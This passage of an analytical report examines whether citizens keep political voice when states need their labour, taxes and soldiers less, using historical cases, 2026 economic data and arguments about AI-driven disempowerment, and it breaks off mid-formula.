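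Politics affects who looks for oil, who invests in extracting it and who keeps the profits. More importantly, oil makes rulers need less from their citizens and gives them more to spend on pleasing or controlling them. Studies of oil income and democracy can't easily separate these two effects. Haber and Menaldo tried to measure dependence directly in 18 countries, using the share of government revenue that came from resources. This measure treats a state that gets $100 a person from oil the same as one that gets $10,000 if oil provides the same share of both budgets.

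Rulers with oil revenue still need soldiers and police who will obey, workers who will keep the wells running and often a foreign power to protect them. The Shah of Iran had plenty of oil revenue in 1978 but fell when demonstrations and strikes spread.

The results are most informative about whether autocracies open up, because few established democracies have come to depend mainly on oil. Of the eleven large producers that Andersen and Ross follow from 1960, Canada and the United States were long-standing democracies. Trinidad became independent as a democracy in 1962 and has remained one. Venezuela had been a democracy for only two years in 1960, and it is the only one of the four that later stopped being one.

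## Does political voice outlast the need that won it?

Norwegians kept their political voice after the oil money arrived. If people elsewhere can also keep the vote once rulers need them less, the history of how they won it is much less useful for predicting whether they will lose it.

Most rich democracies already need fewer soldiers than they did and face weaker unions, which makes a partial test possible.

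### After the draft and the unions

In July 1971, during the Vietnam War, a constitutional amendment gave the vote to Americans aged 18 to 20. Supporters had argued since the Second World War that anyone old enough to fight was old enough to vote. The army drafted its last men in December 1972, but the voting age stayed at 18. In 2023 Vivek Ramaswamy, a candidate for the Republican presidential nomination, proposed raising it to 25 for people who had neither served nor passed a civics test, but the proposal made no progress.

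Other countries went through similar changes. The union figures below are approximate shares of employees, based on OECD estimates.

| Country | End or suspension of conscription | Union members, 1980 | Union members, about 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1960 | 52% | 24% |
| United States | 1973 | 22% | 10% |
| Netherlands | 1997 | 35% | 15% |
| France | 2001 | 18% | 10% |
| Italy | 2005 | 50% | 33% |
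| Germany | 2011 | 35% (West) | 16% |

None of these countries abandoned universal suffrage after they stopped conscripting soldiers. This is partly consistent with the theory that people won the vote because states needed soldiers, since several governments only suspended conscription and might want it back. Sweden stopped in 2010 and decided in 2017 to resume. But Britain ended conscription more than sixty years ago, and nobody there seriously proposes restricting the vote to people the army might need.

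Universal suffrage is a crude measure of political voice, though. Britain cut its top tax rate on earnings from 83 to 40 percent between 1979 and 1988, and the United States cut its top rate from 70 to 28 percent between 1980 and 1988. If mass war had justified taxing the rich heavily, as Scheve and Stasavage argue, these cuts may mean that ordinary people lost influence while keeping the vote. But voters re-elected the governments that made the cuts, so this is uncertain.

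### Pensioners

Most pensioners neither work nor fight, yet politicians are careful not to offend them. In May 1981 President Reagan proposed cutting benefits for Americans who retired early, and within days the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. In 2024 Britain's Labour government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. The government restored the payment to most of them the following year, after heavy losses in local elections.

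Part of the reason is that old people vote at higher rates than the young. In the 2020 American election, 76 percent of citizens aged 65 to 74 voted, compared with 51 percent of those aged 18 to 24. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security, the federal pension program, helped create this habit by giving older people the money and free time to take part in politics, and a benefit to defend.

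Pensioners are an imperfect example of people whom nobody needs, because many own homes and pay taxes. They also earned their pensions by working, and today's workers expect to need the same protection. Poor families on welfare had the same right to vote, but in 1996 Congress ended their guarantee of cash aid and left Social Security alone. Votes may not be necessary for generous pensions. In 2004 the economists Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies spent no more on pensions than other states with similar incomes and age structures.

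### Why the vote is hard to take back

A party that wants to exclude some voters has to win an argument, and perhaps an election, while those people can still vote. Suppose a governing party expects to lose the next election by 45 votes to 55. Thirty of the 100 voters are tenants, of whom 8 support the government and 22 the opposition. If the government excludes all the tenants before the election, it wins by 37 to 33. If it tries and fails, its 8 tenant supporters may switch to the opposition, and it would then lose by 37 to 63. If tenants were split between the parties in the same proportion as other voters, the government would gain nothing by excluding them.

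This helps explain why ending conscription did so little harm to political voice. Young men, union members and pensioners vote for several parties, so no party could expect a clear advantage from taking away their votes. A group is more likely to lose the vote when nearly all its members support the same side and the other side controls the voting rules.

Politicians who lose an election also usually want another chance to win, and judges know that a government able to cancel elections could ignore their rulings too. Germany's constitution even forbids amendments that would abolish democracy. These protections work only if officials enforce them. In the nineteenth century, two large groups of men lost the vote despite a constitution that guaranteed it.

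### France removes three million voters

French men had been voting for only two years when, in March and April 1850, the left won four by-elections in Paris. The conservative majority in the National Assembly responded with the law of May 31, which raised the residence requirement for voters from six months to three years, usually proven by tax records. The Spectator reported that the interior minister, Jules Baroche, complained that the old rule gave power to a "floating mass" with no interest in local affairs. It also pointed out that workers in French towns often had to move, so the new rule would remove many republican voters.

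The electorate fell from about 9.6 million to 6.8 million. Girollet, in *La délimitation de la citoyenneté en Côte-d'Or*, puts the loss at 30 percent nationally and 60 percent in Paris, but at most about 15 percent in the mainly rural department of Côte-d'Or. She warns that officials may have manipulated the local figures.

Opponents collected 527,000 signatures in two weeks despite police harassment, but they did not revolt (Palacios Cerezales, 2020, *France Speaks! Petitioning for Louis-Napoleon in 1851*). The army had crushed the Paris workers in June 1848 and broken up another protest in June 1849, so the Assembly had less reason to fear a revolt. France still needed its workers and soldiers about as much as it had two years earlier.

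President Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte soon gave the men their votes back for his own purposes. The constitution barred him from a second term, and in November 1851 he asked the Assembly to repeal the law that had taken their votes away. In a message that Dickens Journals Online reproduces, he insisted that he was thinking only of the country's welfare. The Assembly refused by seven votes. On December 2 he seized power and restored universal male suffrage by decree the same morning. Later that month, 92 percent of the votes cast in a referendum endorsed him.

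He then made elections matter less, so the excluded men who had regained the vote still lost much of their political voice. The new lower house had 261 members instead of 705 and could not propose laws, according to *Les élections législatives sous le Second Empire* (2022).

In 1874 another conservative assembly considered narrowing the franchise, with a minimum voting age of 25. The Spectator commented that in a society devoted to equality, universal suffrage could never safely be withdrawn. This time the government fell before it could pass its plan. Republicans and Bonapartists both relied on mass voting by then, so the conservatives no longer had a united majority for restricting it.

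### Villages that had practiced voting

The coup of 1851 provoked the largest peasant rebellion in France since 1789. In *Peasants into Citizens*, a Toulouse School of Economics working paper, Degrave, Lopez-Peceño and Rozenas (2024) tested whether earlier experience of voting had made some villages more ready to resist.

They used an 1831 law that let about 2.7 million men elect local councils when only 200,000 could vote for the national parliament. In communes with fewer than 300 inhabitants, the 30 highest taxpayers could vote. In those with 300 to 1,000, a tenth of the population could vote.

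| Inhabitants | Voters | Share of inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 30 | 15% |
| 250 | 30 | 12% |
| 300 | 30 | 10% |
| 350 | 35 | 10% |

The share of voters therefore falls as villages get larger, then stops falling at 300 inhabitants. If voting made people more political, political activity should show a similar bend at that size. Degrave and colleagues looked for this bend in three records: newspaper deliveries in 1847, arrests after the rebellion, and votes against Bonaparte in the referendums of 1851 and 1852. For each record, they compared roughly 4,600 to 6,900 villages close to the threshold.

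A one-percentage-point increase in the share of a village's inhabitants who could vote raised the chance that the village received any newspaper by 14 percentage points. It also raised the chance that anyone from the village took part in the rebellion by 5 points, and the chance of at least one No vote by 7 points.

In a village of 300 people, one percentage point is three men, so these effects look too large. Degrave and colleagues get smaller figures by expressing the franchise as a share of adult men. But they divide the effect by three without also tripling the typical difference between villages, so their figures are about a third of what they should be.

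Some of their checks are reassuring. The bend does not appear when they use population figures from censuses that the law did not rely on, and it mostly disappears when they test false thresholds. However, the effect shrinks toward zero as they include villages with populations further from 300, and census officials seem to have rounded many populations to that number. The results make it plausible that voting encouraged people to organize, but they don't reliably show how much.

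The local voters were the village's highest taxpayers, so the study does not show what voting did for landless laborers. Most villages did not rebel, and the army defeated within weeks those that did.

### The American South after Reconstruction

More than 700,000 Black men registered to vote in the former Confederate states in 1867. Many were still voting in the 1880s, despite widespread violence. Between 1890 and 1908, Southern states adopted new constitutions and laws that used poll taxes, literacy tests and residence rules to stop nearly all Black men from voting. Local officials applied these rules much more strictly to Black men than to white men.

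| State | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | About 67% of eligible Black men registered in 1867 | Less than 6% in 1892 |
| Louisiana | About 130,000 Black men registered in 1896 | 5,320 in 1900 and 1,342 in 1904 |
| Alabama | About 181,000 Black men of voting age in 1900 | About 3,000 registered in 1903 |

Southern planters still depended on Black workers to grow cotton and used the law to keep them from leaving. In 1903 Alabama made it easier to convict a laborer of fraud if he took an advance on his wages and then left. The state's white leaders were binding Black men to their jobs while taking away their votes.

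The federal government stopped protecting Black voters. In 1877 President Hayes ordered troops to stop guarding the last Republican state governments in the South. A bill for federal supervision of elections passed the House of Representatives in 1890 but failed in the Senate. Northern Republicans had less reason to keep trying after 1896, when they won the presidency and both houses of Congress with little help from the South. In 1903 the Supreme Court refused to help Jackson Giles, a Black man whom Alabama had kept off the voter register. The Court said that if the state's white majority was determined to exclude him, he would have to turn to politicians for help.

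Southern Democrats also had a new reason to fear Black votes. In North Carolina, most Republican voters were Black. In 1894 the Republicans joined with the Populists, a party of mainly white farmers, and won control of the legislature. Democrats regained it in 1898 with a violent campaign and overthrew Wilmington's elected government. In 1900 the state added a literacy test for voting to its constitution.

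| | France, 1850 | Southern states, 1890–1908 |
|---|---|---|
| Need for the group's work | Little changed | Little changed |
| Fear of revolt | Lower since the army's victory in 1848 | Low |
| Fear of the group's votes | Higher after the left's victories | Higher where poor whites were possible allies |
| Outside enforcement | None | Washington had given up |
| Powerful allies | None until Bonaparte needed voters | Northern Republicans had lost interest |

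In both cases, people were still needed, but this did not protect their vote when their opponents controlled the rules and had little to fear. Enforcement made the difference again in the 1960s. The share of eligible Black citizens registered in Mississippi rose from about 7 percent in 1964 to about 60 percent in 1967, after the Voting Rights Act sent federal officials to register them.

### Has anyone tested it properly?

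The peaceful cases share a weakness as evidence, because in each one a single kind of need shrank while others remained, and those others may have been protecting the vote. When France stopped conscripting young men, it still needed them to work and pay taxes. Unions lost members, but their former members kept their jobs.

Few strikes won people the vote through lost production alone, but strikes have sometimes clearly helped people keep it. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared Wolfgang Kapp chancellor. The army refused to fire on them, and the elected government fled. Unions and governing parties called a general strike, which up to 12 million people joined. Trains stopped, Berlin lost its electricity, and civil servants and the central bank refused to cooperate. Kapp gave up after less than five days.

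Soldiers can protect elections by hesitating to carry out orders. President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024 and sent troops to the parliament, but lawmakers got inside and voted within hours to lift it. The Constitutional Court later attributed the quick vote partly to resistance by citizens and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

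The Pacific island of Nauru came closer to not needing its people. After independence in 1968, phosphate exports funded its government, which charged no income tax and had no army, and foreigners did much of the mining. Nauru remained an electoral democracy. But it had only a few thousand citizens, so its politicians were the voters' neighbors and relatives. They also had no force that could easily have kept them in power.

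Statistics about the survival of democracy have the same limitation as the peaceful cases. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) uses a century of data to argue that economic development and competition between parties protect democracies, and that most recover from backsliding. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study in which only a fifth of democracies that had begun to slide toward autocracy avoided a breakdown. The findings probably differ partly because the studies count different declines as backsliding. Treisman (2021) used the economy and history of the United States to estimate that its risk of breakdown was extremely low. Almost all the rich democracies in such data became rich through their citizens' work, so the data can't show whether wealth would protect democracy if it came from somewhere else.

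In the blog post *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) raised an early version of this worry. He noted that dictatorship had been normal for about five thousand years, while widespread democracy had lasted about two hundred, no longer than some trends that later reversed, such as witch-hunting. He gave a roughly four-in-five chance that, if people and states still existed in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people would live in democracies. One reader objected that he had not counted how many two-century trends continued, and Garfinkel agreed that a database of such trends would help.

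Garfinkel's other argument starts from Acemoglu and Robinson's later work on industrialization. Factories are harder to divide among the poor than land, and their owners benefit from educated workers, so industrial elites have less to fear from voters than landowners did. They also have more to fear from urban crowds and conscripts. Garfinkel thought that full automation would reverse both changes. Many people would depend on welfare and might demand radical redistribution, while elites would no longer gain from educating them or lose from their strikes. He described modern democracy as belonging to the period between industrialization and automation.

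Much of this reasoning concerns why elites accept democracy, and the countries that ended conscription show that people can keep the vote after a reason for granting it has disappeared. But Garfinkel also expected machines to replace strikers and suppress protests, which matters for whether an existing democracy survives. Kapp's coup failed because he could not run Germany without the people who refused to work for him.

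## How much states still need people in 2026

Statistical agencies record how much employers pay for work, where tax revenue comes from and how many soldiers serve. These figures show roughly how much states use their people, but not how much harm a refusal like the one that defeated Kapp would do today. No government publishes an estimate of that harm.

### Workers' share of income

The labor share is the fraction of national income paid to people for their work. In American businesses outside farming, it fell from 63.9 percent in early 2000 (Popular Information, *A new low for American workers*, 2026) to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest level since records began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The index in FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) implies a share of about 56.5 percent in 2017, so roughly two-thirds of the fall since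 2000 came before that year, well before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Daily Sabah's *US workers' share of GDP slides to fresh record low* (2026) attributes the long decline to weaker unions, the movement of factories abroad and, more recently, automation.

| Economy | Labor share | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 53.0% (third quarter of 2026) | All workers' pay, as a share of nonfarm business output |
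| Germany | 54.0% (second quarter of 2026) | Employees' pay, as a share of GDP |
| France | 51.7% (second quarter of 2026) | The same |
| Italy | 41.2% (second quarter of 2026) | The same |
| World | 52.6% (2025) | Employees' pay and labor income of the self-employed, as a share of GDP |

The European figures come from iz.sk's *Share of salaries on GDP* (2026), which republishes Eurostat data. The world figure, 53.0 percent for 2015, comes from the United Nations' *Reduced inequalities*. The rows are not directly comparable because the European figures leave out the income of self-employed people, and Italy has many of them.

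The labor share is a poor measure of leverage because it doesn't capture how much workers could disrupt by stopping work. The 40 signalmen in the earlier coalfield example would earn a tiny part of the coalfield's income but could halt all of its sales. Norway's labor share is only 44.5 percent, largely because of oil and gas, yet about half of its employees belong to unions, a far higher proportion than in Germany. The labor share can also fall because workers have lost bargaining power, even if employers need them as much as before.

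Hours worked are a more direct sign of need. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, the output of American nonfarm businesses rose by 2.3 percent and hours worked rose by 0.2 percent, so nearly all of the growth came from higher output per hour.

### AI in firms and jobs for the young

In early May 2026, 19.8 percent of American firms reported using AI in the previous two weeks, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Among firms with at least 250 employees, the figure was 37 percent. Comparisons with earlier years are difficult because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 from AI used to produce goods or services to AI used in any business function.

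Other surveys give much higher figures. In a survey of executives at about 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, 69 percent said their firms used AI, according to @IT's *AIで生産性は上がらない？* (2026). The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports 86 percent among small businesses, but the owners were all former participants in a Goldman Sachs training program. Part of the gap exists because the Census Bureau counts a two-person shop and a large corporation equally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which uses the bureau's data for November 2025 to January 2026, found that the 18 percent of firms that used AI employed 32 percent of workers. Most of these firms used it in three or fewer functions, such as sales.

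A firm can use AI without needing fewer people. More than 90 percent of the executives in the four-country survey said that AI had not affected employment at their firms between 2023 and 2025. They expected it to reduce employment by 0.7 percent over the following three years.

The clearest sign of falling demand for workers is among the young. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) studied American payroll records covering at least 3.5 million people a month. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the less exposed ones, a relative fall of about 19 percent. More experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them.

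Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the difference in trends predates ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than their sample, which overrepresents large firms. But the gap has kept widening, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks themselves.

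Nobody has found a general loss of jobs. Even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, total employment in the payroll sample grew by about 4 percent, compared with 6 percent overall. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* reports that the mix of occupations stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The Budget Lab at Yale produced the data for that article. Its further analysis in October 2026 found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

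Employers in 2026 still depend on human work almost as much as they did before ChatGPT. The exception is graduate hiring, which may reduce workers' leverage later because graduates who are never hired can't go on strike. Experienced workers might gain bargaining power for a while if firms train fewer potential replacements. The economist Doug Elmendorf warns in Harvard Gazette's *Why AI hasn’t triggered mass layoffs — yet* (2026) that AI's effects on the labor market so far have "very little predictive power" for its effects in five years or more.

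### Where governments get their money

Taxes in the rich countries of the OECD averaged about 34 percent of GDP in 2024. In 2023, according to the OECD, social contributions, which employers and workers pay mainly on wages, supplied about 25 percent of the average country's tax revenue. Personal income taxes supplied about 24 percent, taxes on goods and services 31 percent, and taxes on corporate profits 12 percent. Because personal income taxes also cover dividends and other income from property, somewhat less than half of revenue comes directly from work. Workers also pay much of the taxes on goods and services.

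Countries differ widely from these averages. Germany gets nearly two-fifths of its tax revenue from social contributions, while Denmark collects almost none and relies on income tax. Ireland already depends heavily on a few companies. In 2024 corporation tax brought in more than a quarter of its tax revenue, not counting social contributions, and ten corporate groups paid more than half of that corporation tax. Employees' pay is only 28.9 percent of Irish GDP, because multinationals record large profits there. Irish voters have not lost political voice as a result, but a government in this position has to care what those companies want, since they could record their profits elsewhere.

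### If the labor share fell to 40 percent

Suppose national income is 100 and the labor share falls from 60 to 40 percent. The government taxes income from work at 30 percent, income from capital at 15 percent and consumer spending at 20 percent. Workers spend 90 percent of their after-tax income, and owners of capital spend 50 percent. These rates are invented, but they produce a mix of revenue close to the OECD average.

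| Source of revenue | Labor share of 60% | Labor share of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on work | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| Tax on capital income | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Tax on spending | 11.0 | 10.1 |
| Total | 35.0 | 31.1 |

Revenue falls by about 11 percent. Taxes on income from work, including the taxes workers pay when they spend it, supply 73 percent of revenue before the change and 55 percent after. Revenue from the tax on spending hardly falls, because owners of capital spend more as workers spend less.

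The government could recover the lost revenue by raising the tax on capital income from 15 to about 22 percent, if the owners did not move their capital abroad. It would also lose no revenue if automation made the economy 12 percent larger. The state could therefore stay solvent after a large fall in the labor share, but it would depend more on people whose money is easier to move. As Bates and Lien argued, rulers have the most reason to respect the wishes of such taxpayers.

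Workers also supply savings that pay for investment, a form of dependence that tax figures don't measure. Edhan and Hellman (2026) ask when automation could continue without this money in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*. In their example, owners of capital save 17 before the change and 25.5 after it, so further automation that required an investment of 20 a year would depend on workers' savings at first but not later. This result is theoretical, and they do not estimate how close any real economy is to that point. Their model also shows that total pay can shrink as jobs disappear while average pay in the remaining jobs holds steady or rises, so a large fall in the need for workers might not show up in average wages.

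Governments in most rich countries still get most of their revenue from people who work. Income taxes and social contributions have together stayed close to half of government revenue since 1990. But workers can't easily withhold money that employers deduct from their pay, so governments mainly need them to keep earning and spending.

### Conscription returns in small numbers

Several European governments have brought back or extended military service since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

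| Country | Change | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Women who turn 18 after July 1, 2025 enter the draft lottery on the same terms as men; service rises from 4 to 11 months in 2026 | Yes, if volunteers are too few |
| Croatia | Parliament voted in October 2025 to restore two months of training, for about 4,000 recruits a year | Yes, for men |
| Germany | From January 2026, men turning 18 must answer a questionnaire about serving | Service is voluntary, but parliament can vote for a draft |
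| France | A ten-month service begins in 2026 with 3,000 places, and is due to reach 50,000 by 2035 | No |

These forces are far smaller than the mass armies of the twentieth century. Germany wants 260,000 soldiers and 200,000 reservists by the mid-2030s, together about 0.5 percent of its population, compared with the roughly 20 percent it drafted in the First World War. It hopes to attract enough recruits with good pay, so young Germans can bargain over wages before the state has to consider conscription. In Denmark, women became liable for the draft 110 years after they gained the vote, which reverses the order in which citizens supposedly earn rights through service.

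### Ukraine's drones and its shortage of soldiers

Ukraine's army uses more drones than almost any other, yet it has far too few soldiers. In 2024 Ukraine lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25. In 2025 it offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a million hryvnias, about $24,000, for a year's service. In January 2026 its defense minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and that the authorities were looking for 2 million men who had avoided mobilization.

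Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense research organization, estimated in February 2025 that small drones accounted for 60 to 70 percent of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment in the war in Ukraine. They also reported that 60 to 80 percent of Ukraine's first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers through a camera, failed to reach their target, depending partly on the pilot's skill.

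By a rough calculation, launching these drones takes few people. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million of them in 2025, or 12,300 a day. If a crew of four (a pilot, a navigator, a technician and a driver) launches ten drones a day, about 4,900 people could launch them all. Three sets of crews taking turns would need about 15,000 people, less than 2 percent of an army of roughly 880,000.

Most other soldiers do work that drones have not taken over. Infantry hold positions, and others move supplies, evacuate the wounded, repair vehicles and run air defenses. Larger drones need more staff. In 2011 the US Air Force said it took 168 people to keep one Predator in the air for 24 hours, including mechanics and the analysts who watched its video.

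Ground robots have begun to replace soldiers in some of the most dangerous jobs. Ukraine planned to give its troops 15,000 of them in 2025, mainly to carry supplies and wounded soldiers. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with only robots and drones, which soldiers controlled from a distance. Another unit reported in late 2025 that a robot with a machine gun had covered a position for 45 days, but soldiers had to service and reload it every two days.

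Making the machines takes people too. Ukrainian officials have said that the defense industry employs about 300,000 people. Many of the motors, batteries and cameras come from China, so Ukraine also depends on Chinese workers and on the Chinese government, which Ukrainian citizens cannot influence.

Drones have not reduced Ukraine's overall need for soldiers, partly because Russia uses them too, which makes every trench and supply road more dangerous. Soldiers have gained money and some leniency because the state needs them. In 2024 parliament let soldiers who had left their units without permission for the first time return without prosecution. But the need for soldiers has not led to elections, which Ukrainian law forbids under martial law.

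In the rest of Europe, the need for soldiers is rising from a low level, and governments are seeking soldiers aged about 18 to 25. In the United States, employers in the occupations most exposed to AI are hiring fewer people in nearly the same age group.

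## What AI would change in each mechanism

States in 2026 still need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Several writers expect political voice to shrink if AI ends that need, but they disagree about how.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments serve their people partly because voters control them and partly because a state needs people to work, pay taxes and staff its offices. They think this dependence may matter more than elections, and that it is easy to overlook because no state has ever been without it. AI could end this dependence without anyone planning to. A ministry might replace clerks with software to save money, and an army might replace soldiers to keep up with its rivals. If enough institutions do the same, citizens lose their influence over all of them, and eventually politicians may lose theirs too.

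Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, focus more on what rulers and owners stand to gain. They think states and companies look after people who bring them money or can remove them from power. A government now recovers much of the cost of a school when its pupils grow up and pay taxes, but it would recover nothing if AI did the jobs they would have had. The title adapts the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to do worse for their people than countries with more varied economies.

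Von Knebel adds that democracies could lose the advantages that have helped them compete with dictatorships. The Soviet government could not process enough information to plan its economy well, but AI might allow a central government to plan effectively. Democracies have also tended to have better weapons and more loyal soldiers. These advantages would matter less if AI designed the weapons and machines did the fighting.

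If von Knebel is right, dictatorships should begin to outperform democracies. If Drago and Laine are right, governments should spend less on people whose work no longer brings in money. The drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe would be the hardest of the three changes to detect, because elections could continue while deciding less and less.

### Revolt

AI could make revolt much harder. Police can already collect more messages, location records and camera footage than they have time to examine, and AI could examine all of it. A government that identified organizers this way could arrest them before a crowd formed.

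But AI might also give people more reason to revolt. The earlier example based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model shows both effects, using new numbers invented for this report. Suppose automated policing cuts the share of the economy that the poor can expect from a revolt from 0.5 to 0.3, either because the fighting destroys more or because a revolt worth half the economy succeeds only six times in ten and otherwise leaves the rebels with nothing. A revolt is then worth 3.75 to a poor person, less than the 5 they get under the old order, so nobody revolts and the elite concedes neither the vote nor handouts.

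Suppose automation also reduces what a poor person owns, which is mostly skills, from 0.5 to 0.2, while the economy stays the same size. A rich person then owns 4.2 instead of 3. The old order is worth only 2 to the poor, so they gain from any revolt that leaves them more than 0.16 of the economy.

| | Original example | Stronger policing | Stronger policing and poorer people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy left after a revolt (μ) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
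| Capital of a poor person (*h*) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Value of the old order to a poor person | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Value of revolt | 6.25 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| Value of democracy | 7 | 7 | 5.2 |
| Chance of a dangerous year above which handouts are enough (*q*\*) | 0.58 | No threat, so no concession | 0.50 |

The last figure comes from setting the value of the largest possible handouts, 5.2 − 2.88 × (1 − *q*), equal to 3.75. Falling incomes bring back the threat of revolt, so the elite again has to offer handouts or the vote. Stronger repression has the opposite effect. If policing cut the yield of a revolt to 0.15, even people this poor would not revolt.

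The threat of revolt could return even if no one became poorer. If the economy doubled and all the gains went to the rich, a poor person would still own 0.5, but revolt would be worth 7.5 because there would be more to seize. But the rich would also have more reason to pay for police. If a poor person owned 0.2, democracy would cost a rich person 12.8 instead of 8.

Drago and Laine discuss evidence that threats can make even oil-rich rulers share the wealth. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. Oman cut child mortality from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while the rate in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to whether rulers faced a credible threat of revolt. The comparison is a little unfair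 to Equatorial Guinea, which produced little oil before the 1990s.

Drago and Laine doubt that threats would work as well against a government with advanced AI. Such a government could detect nearly all of them in time. The commitment problem would also remain, since a ruler who had made concessions could later return to repression.

Von Knebel raises the opposite possibility, that autonomous weapons might spread to groups outside government and make rulers more afraid. This would probably do little for political voice, because a weapon that lets a dozen people destroy a power station gives leverage to that small group rather than to the majority, and extending the vote would not necessarily satisfy them. Rulers could also use the danger to justify more surveillance.

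### Fighting and the power to refuse

An army of machines would end the bargain that Ticchi and Vindigni describe, because machines would fight without being given the vote or money. Partial automation might also end it. In the earlier example, fighting hard cost a soldier 0.6, and cash could replace the vote if that cost fell below about 0.45. If drones let most soldiers work far from the front and so cut the cost to 0.3, the elite could pay them and keep its monopoly of power. In Ukraine, though, drones have so far raised the cost of fighting for the infantry.

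Drago and Laine compare AI with bronze, following a 2024 study called *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of charioteers could have the best weapons. Iron was plentiful enough to arm many foot soldiers, and power became less concentrated. This argument uses the same kind of reasoning as the theory of a hoplite revolution in Greece, which Raaflaub and other historians reject, so it is weak support for a prediction about AI.

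Rulers also need soldiers and police to control their own people. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a government cannot harm the communities its security forces come from too much, because those forces could overthrow it or stand aside while others did. Soldiers can also refuse orders, as much of the Petrograd garrison did in 1917. Civil servants can delay a decision, warn the people it would hurt or interpret a rule generously.

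This power to refuse protects people who have no leverage of their own, as when a policeman won't fire on pensioners whose work nobody needs. How well it protects them depends on how many people a ruler needs to carry out an order. Suppose 5 percent of an army of 100,000 would obey any command. Those 5,000 soldiers are too few if seizing the capital takes 20,000. But if 1,000 operators with armed robots could do it, the ruler could choose all of them from the 5,000. Automation could therefore make refusal ineffective long before it replaced every soldier.

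Designers could build machines that refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controls the software could remove that restriction. Kulveit and colleagues expect rulers to like AI officials, provided that rulers can control them, partly because such officials would not challenge authority out of personal conviction. Some of the officers' leverage might pass to the engineers who maintain the systems. Drago and Laine are unsure whether coups would become easier, since a plotter would need fewer people but software could strictly limit who may give orders.

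Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could draft laws, interpret them and decide cases. People might then need AI just to understand their rights. But human discretion hasn't always protected citizens. Registrars in the American South used it to keep Black men from voting, and an automated registrar that treated everyone alike would have been fairer. Replacing officials with AI is more dangerous when the people in power want to do something that most officials would find wrong.

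### Work

Strikes would put less pressure on employers if employers could use AI to do the strikers' work. This could happen before AI permanently replaced any workers, because a company could keep its staff and use AI in their place only during a strike.

The workers who remained might have more leverage for a time. In the earlier coalfield, a strike by 10,000 miners cost the owners 10 francs a day per striker. If machines cut all the coal and 200 technicians kept them running, a strike by the technicians would cost the owners 500 francs a day per striker. The other 9,800 people could no longer stop production by striking. They would depend on the technicians to bargain for them, which the technicians would have little reason to do.

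Kulveit and colleagues illustrate a similar pattern with a simplified model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks and collapse before it takes over the last. If that is right, good wages would be weak evidence that workers' leverage was safe. Drago and Laine expect large companies to stop hiring junior staff before they dismiss anyone, which resembles the pattern among young Americans in the jobs most exposed to AI.

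The effect on schools is less certain. Drago and Laine expect governments to stop funding them once educated workers no longer bring in money. Kulveit and colleagues also attribute public education to states' dependence on their people, citing Agustina Paglayan's 2022 study among others. But Paglayan traced many schools to rulers' fear of disorder. A government that still feared disorder could keep schools open, though pupils might not learn much that helped them challenge it.

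Being needed has also harmed workers, as it did under serfdom. But in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, an employer who no longer wants a worker's effort has no reason to pay for guards. If AI ended the need for workers, it would therefore remove a major motive for forced labor.

AI might also remove landowners' reason to keep people on the land. In the example based on Domar's theory, the landowner took 60 of a serf family's 100 bushels. If a machine could work the plot for the equivalent of 10 bushels, he would get 90 by evicting the family. Landlords in the Scottish Highlands similarly cleared tenants from their estates in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries because sheep paid better.

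Coercion might even increase while AI can do some jobs but not others. Suppose a worker still produces 100 in a job that AI can't do, while pay in other jobs falls from 40 to 15 because AI can do them. Her employer would gain more from controlling her, and she would have fewer good alternatives.

### Taxation

If people earn less from work, governments can't raise as much by taxing it. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of GDP:

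(1 − α) / [1 + ε(1 − α)]

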